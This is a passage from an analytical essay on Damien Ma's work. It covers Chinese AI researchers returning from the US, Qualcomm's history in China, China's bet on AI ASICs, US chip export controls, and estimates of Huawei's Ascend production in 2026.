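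A headcount understates the importance of the ten who went back, because it counts a future founder's departure the same as a postdoc's. Five are professors at leading universities, two have senior posts at technology giants and two founded companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models that many American start-ups now build on.

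However, Fortune (2026) reports, citing Stanford's AI Index, that the number of AI scholars moving to the US has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the past year, although more still enter than leave. If both figures are right, arrivals had fallen by about 45 percent before the past year's drop. Some of that drop could reflect delays in recording recent moves. The figures also cover all nationalities, so they don't show how much of the decline is among Chinese scholars.

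In a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) notes that Chinese enrollment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, and argues that shutting students out will probably weaken US research more than it weakens China. American doctoral programs could lose many students, since people on temporary visas earn 59 percent of US doctorates in computer science, according to Brookings. Stay rates leave out students who never come, so the US could keep nearly everyone who graduates there and still fall behind.

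Recent graduates may also be leaving more often than the people in the 2019 sample did. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around them return to China. That is one person's impression, but it is well above the 10 percent in the 2020 Tracker. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) also describes a growing number of researchers going back, but lacks the follow-up needed to show how large the change is.

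### What China offers

The Straits Times reports that China is struggling to recruit foreign researchers, even though it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered them large grants in the past two years. The Carnegie data are consistent with this. If there are 30 China-educated researchers in the US for each US-educated one in China, the sample of more than 10,000 includes only about 50 US-educated researchers in China.

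China has had more success with its own graduates, and much of the effort comes from companies. At NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego, ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all ran booths to recruit people who might return. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them.

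Better jobs probably matter more than any of these incentives. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that five or ten years ago, people who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the US, but that they no longer do. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance made the same point about their own choice. The rise of companies such as DeepSeek has shown others that they can have a successful AI career without working for an American employer. Damien Ma and Yang cite both tighter US visa policy and China's booming AI industry, but their data cannot show how much of the change each caused.

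### What author lists leave out

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, reports a similar trend at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. American papers there outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021, but the two were almost level in 2025. This supports the NeurIPS findings, though both conferences attract the same kind of researcher, so data from either would leave out the same people.

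Growth in the conference makes the shares easier to misread. The US share of authors fell from 59 to 34 percent in six years, yet the number of authors in the US rose from about 3,000 to nearly 9,000. For the most part China added researchers faster than the US did. Nor are these 9,000 people all comparable to the 3,000. The organizers accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, Nikkei Asia reports, or about 25 percent, compared with 22 percent in 2019. (The Carnegie total of 5,823 probably includes papers from the conference's smaller tracks.)

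Work that companies don't publish is a more serious gap, and its effect on the comparison has probably changed. In 2021, *Global AI Talent Flows* argued that the Tracker was missing a great deal of talent at Chinese technology companies, since the only Chinese institutions in its ranking were two universities. It also predicted that China's shares would rise over the coming decades, and they rose within about five years. Now that the leading American laboratories publish less, the same gap may hide more people in the US, but an author list can't show which country has more researchers whose work goes unpublished.

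AI systems also do a growing share of the research, so what a country's laboratories can discover depends less on how many skilled people the country has. A company that gives more of its experiments to AI agents can do more research without hiring anyone, as long as it has enough chips to run them.

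## Ma on China's chip industry and US pressure

### Qualcomm's bargain with Beijing

Ma wrote about chips before writing about AI researchers. *From Windfalls to Pitfalls* (MacroPolo, 2018), Ma's history of Qualcomm in China, explains how the American chip company came to earn most of its revenue in a country whose government wanted to stop depending on it.

Qualcomm owned the key patents on CDMA, a way of carrying many phone calls on the same radio frequencies by giving each call its own code. Beijing preferred the rival European standard, GSM, which didn't come with hefty royalties. But in 1999 China needed American support to join the World Trade Organization, and Premier Zhu Rongji backed Qualcomm's entry. In return, the telecoms minister, Wu Jichuan, asked for a phone that also worked on GSM, lower royalties, and the design of Qualcomm's CDMA chipset. Ma thinks Wu wanted to be able to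 drop the technology at will, use it cheaply, and let China make its own chips. Joining the WTO mattered more, so Qualcomm got in without meeting these demands.

Qualcomm then earned money twice on many phones, by selling the manufacturer a chip and by charging a royalty of up to 5 percent of the finished phone's price. In Ma's example, the royalty on a $400 phone is $20. If the manufacturer adds a better camera and a bigger screen and doubles the price, the royalty doubles too, although the phone contains no more Qualcomm technology. Critics called this "double dipping". By 2014 Qualcomm was earning more in China than in the rest of the world.

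In February 2015, after a 14-month antitrust investigation, Chinese regulators fined Qualcomm $975 million. This was China's largest corporate penalty yet, but Crowell & Moring's *Qualcomm's $975 Million China Settlement* (2015) notes that the press treated it as a relative win for the company. The change in royalties probably mattered more in the long run. Qualcomm agreed to calculate them on 65 percent of a phone's price, which cut the charge on a $400 3G phone from $20 to $13. Eight months later, Qualcomm formed a joint venture with Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to develop more advanced chips. Beijing now had lower royalties and some help with making chips, sixteen years after Wu's demands.

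Beijing had also tried to do without Qualcomm. It ordered China Mobile to build an entire network on a Chinese 3G standard that no carrier abroad used, and China Mobile lost 10 percent of its market share in four years. Huawei had more success by paying for years of research on 5G.

Ma concluded that Qualcomm was in a "paradoxical position" because China supplied more than 60 percent of its revenue and was also the market most likely to produce its replacement. That share probably overstates Qualcomm's dependence on Chinese consumers, since many phones assembled in China are sold abroad. Ma also argued that Beijing would have blocked Qualcomm's purchase of the chipmaker NXP even without the trade war. The long conflict over patents makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

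In June 2019, in MacroPolo's *Is China Running Out of Retaliatory Ammunition in the Trade War?*, Ma calculated that Beijing had not yet put tariffs on $44 billion of its annual imports from the US. Aircraft and processor chips made up $21 billion of that, and Beijing had spared them because it couldn't easily replace them. Only 8 percent of China's processor chip imports came from the US, but customs figures usually go by where a chip is made, so that share leaves out American-designed chips made in Taiwan.

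### The bet on ASICs

Three months later, in MacroPolo's *Chip on the Shoulder* (2019), Ma examined how China might escape this dependence. After more than thirty years of state plans, China still bought 90 percent of its chips from foreign companies, for about $200 billion a year. American and South Korean companies dominated ordinary chips such as memory and phone processors. AI chips made up only 1 percent of global chip sales, but Ma expected them to grow quickly, and China seemed to have a chance in one type of AI chip.

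The argument depends on how chips handle a neural network. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs x by learned weights w and adds up the results:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, has a few powerful cores that are good at long chains of varied instructions but can do relatively few multiplications at once. A GPU, which Nvidia first sold for video-game graphics, has thousands of simpler units that do the same calculation on different numbers at the same time. Ma gives the example of training a system to recognize photos of cats, for which Google used 16,000 CPUs and Nvidia needed only 48 GPUs.

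An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is even more specialized. Its designers lay out the circuits for one kind of calculation and leave out whatever that calculation doesn't need. This saves energy and space, but the chip may be useless if researchers switch to a different kind of model.

American companies dominated GPUs, so Ma saw ASICs as a "white space" for China. Ma cited estimates that ASICs could be ten times as efficient as GPUs. They are expensive to design, but Ma wrote that each chip might cost only a few cents to make. If a design costs $50 million, it adds $50 to each chip in a run of a million but 50 cents in a run of 100 million, so ASICs favor a country with a huge electronics market. Phones, cameras and sensors would need such chips. Because each ASIC is custom-made, one company's success doesn't shut out others.

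Ma described China's bet without predicting that it would succeed, though the article says it makes "both technological and market sense".

### What the argument left out

China could design an ASIC without being able to manufacture it. Ma had written in the Qualcomm study that few Chinese companies could make even 14-nanometer chips, but the 2019 article barely discusses factories and never mentions the foreign machines inside them. It also omits Washington's decision that year to stop American companies from supplying Huawei without a license. A Chinese company entering the "white space" would still need foreign design software, factories and tools, and the US had just shown it was willing to cut off supplies.

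Huawei's Ascend chips for neural networks are the obvious test of Ma's argument. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, breached export restrictions by making about 3 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for a Chinese company acting as Huawei's proxy. So although Huawei designed the chips, it relied on a non-Chinese company for much of the manufacturing.

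The estimate of a few cents per chip may suit a simple sensor, but not a chip for training large models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's newest Ascend. One reason such chips cost so much is that a single defect can ruin a die. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that work is about

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

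Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters when it moved from the Ascend 910C to the 950. At a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimeter, the share of dies that work would rise from 26 to 45 percent. Epoch thinks Huawei probably made the change to raise this share, since it now depends more on SMIC, whose manufacturing process is less mature than TSMC's.

Software was another barrier. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a platform called CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is years behind. According to Epoch, when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

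Ma also described the GPU market as practically an American oligopoly. This is hard to reconcile with Ma's claim earlier that year that the US clearly led in talent but not in hardware. Ma may have thought that ASICs would soon make the GPU lead irrelevant, but does not argue this in either article.

### The export controls

Ma's chip articles at MacroPolo all predate the main US controls by at least three years, and other authors produced MacroPolo's 2020 project on chip supply chains. What follows therefore tests Ma's 2019 argument and is not evidence of Ma's opinion of the controls.

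On 7 October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and the parts for building those machines. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the years since as a cycle of rules and workarounds. The first rules covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 and 300. In October 2023 the US dropped the data-speed test, lowered the limit on processing power and added a limit on processing power per unit of chip area. In December 2024 it also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips at high speed.

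The US has since loosened some chip controls and tightened others. It now licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's current chips. But on 19 November 2026 it began to restrict the use of chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold. That threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model.

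Beijing has limited imports too. In July 2026 it was reportedly preparing to allow some H200 purchases to ease a shortage of training chips, while keeping its goal of self-sufficiency (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). That month a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). The US had licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

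### Chinese AI chips in 2026

Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips would also be nearly seven times as powerful on average, so its total output would be about 25 times Huawei's (the equivalent of 23 million H100s against 880,000). In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) consider Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

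Memory is the main limit for now. Epoch's estimates for 2026 show how few of Huawei's chips combine fast memory with a purely Chinese supply:

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

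In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top is about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Nearly all the chips are 910Cs, many of which contain dies from TSMC, so China probably couldn't have built this much capacity alone.

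DeepSeek's statement of 1 December is the best evidence of progress. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, although their requests averaged 98,000 tokens (word fragments). That is fast, but the system had stored its work on most of those tokens and didn't have to process them again. DeepSeek gave no figure for Ascend's share of its traffic, and the code it released also runs on Nvidia chips. The sample covers only inference (running a finished model), and Ascend had previously failed in training.

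### Slower progress or faster self-reliance

The best argument that the controls slowed China is based on what Huawei specifically lacks. Huawei was already behind Nvidia before 2022, so a gap alone proves little. But SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and it fits only half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the HBM ban took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei used slower memory in the 950PR because of that shortage. Even the TSMC breach supports this argument, because it gave Huawei dies equivalent to about 1 million H100s, more than Epoch expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

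The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, which roughly fits Epoch's numbers. It also claims that a hundredfold increase by 2027 would still leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That doesn't fit Epoch's numbers, because a hundred times Epoch's figure for Huawei would be almost four times Nvidia's 2026 production.

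Beijing's heavy spending on chips isn't enough to make the opposite case, because the plans and funds that Ma described go back to 1986. The US controls changed customers' behavior. China's 3G standard had failed because better foreign ones were available and nobody wanted the Chinese version. By making Nvidia's chips scarce, the US gave Huawei customers that have skilled engineers and would otherwise have bought American chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that Huawei supplies hardware DeepSeek can't get elsewhere, and DeepSeek writes the software that makes the hardware useful. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. Chinese demand is already so strong that Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

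CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written after the 2023 update, warned that lost sales in China would hurt American companies too, leaving them less money for research.

The two cases are compatible, because a country can make more of its own chips and still have fewer chips in total than it would have had under free trade. So far the evidence that China has less computing power is stronger than the evidence that it can replace what it lost. Self-reliance has advanced furthest in software and inference, and least in memory and manufacturing, which Ma's 2019 article hardly discussed.

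The US controls are responsible for only part of the shortage. In November 2026, CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны*, a report in the Russian trade press, described hundreds of thousands of H200s sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them into the mainland. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so even 200,000 of them would equal nearly a quarter of Huawei's output for the year.
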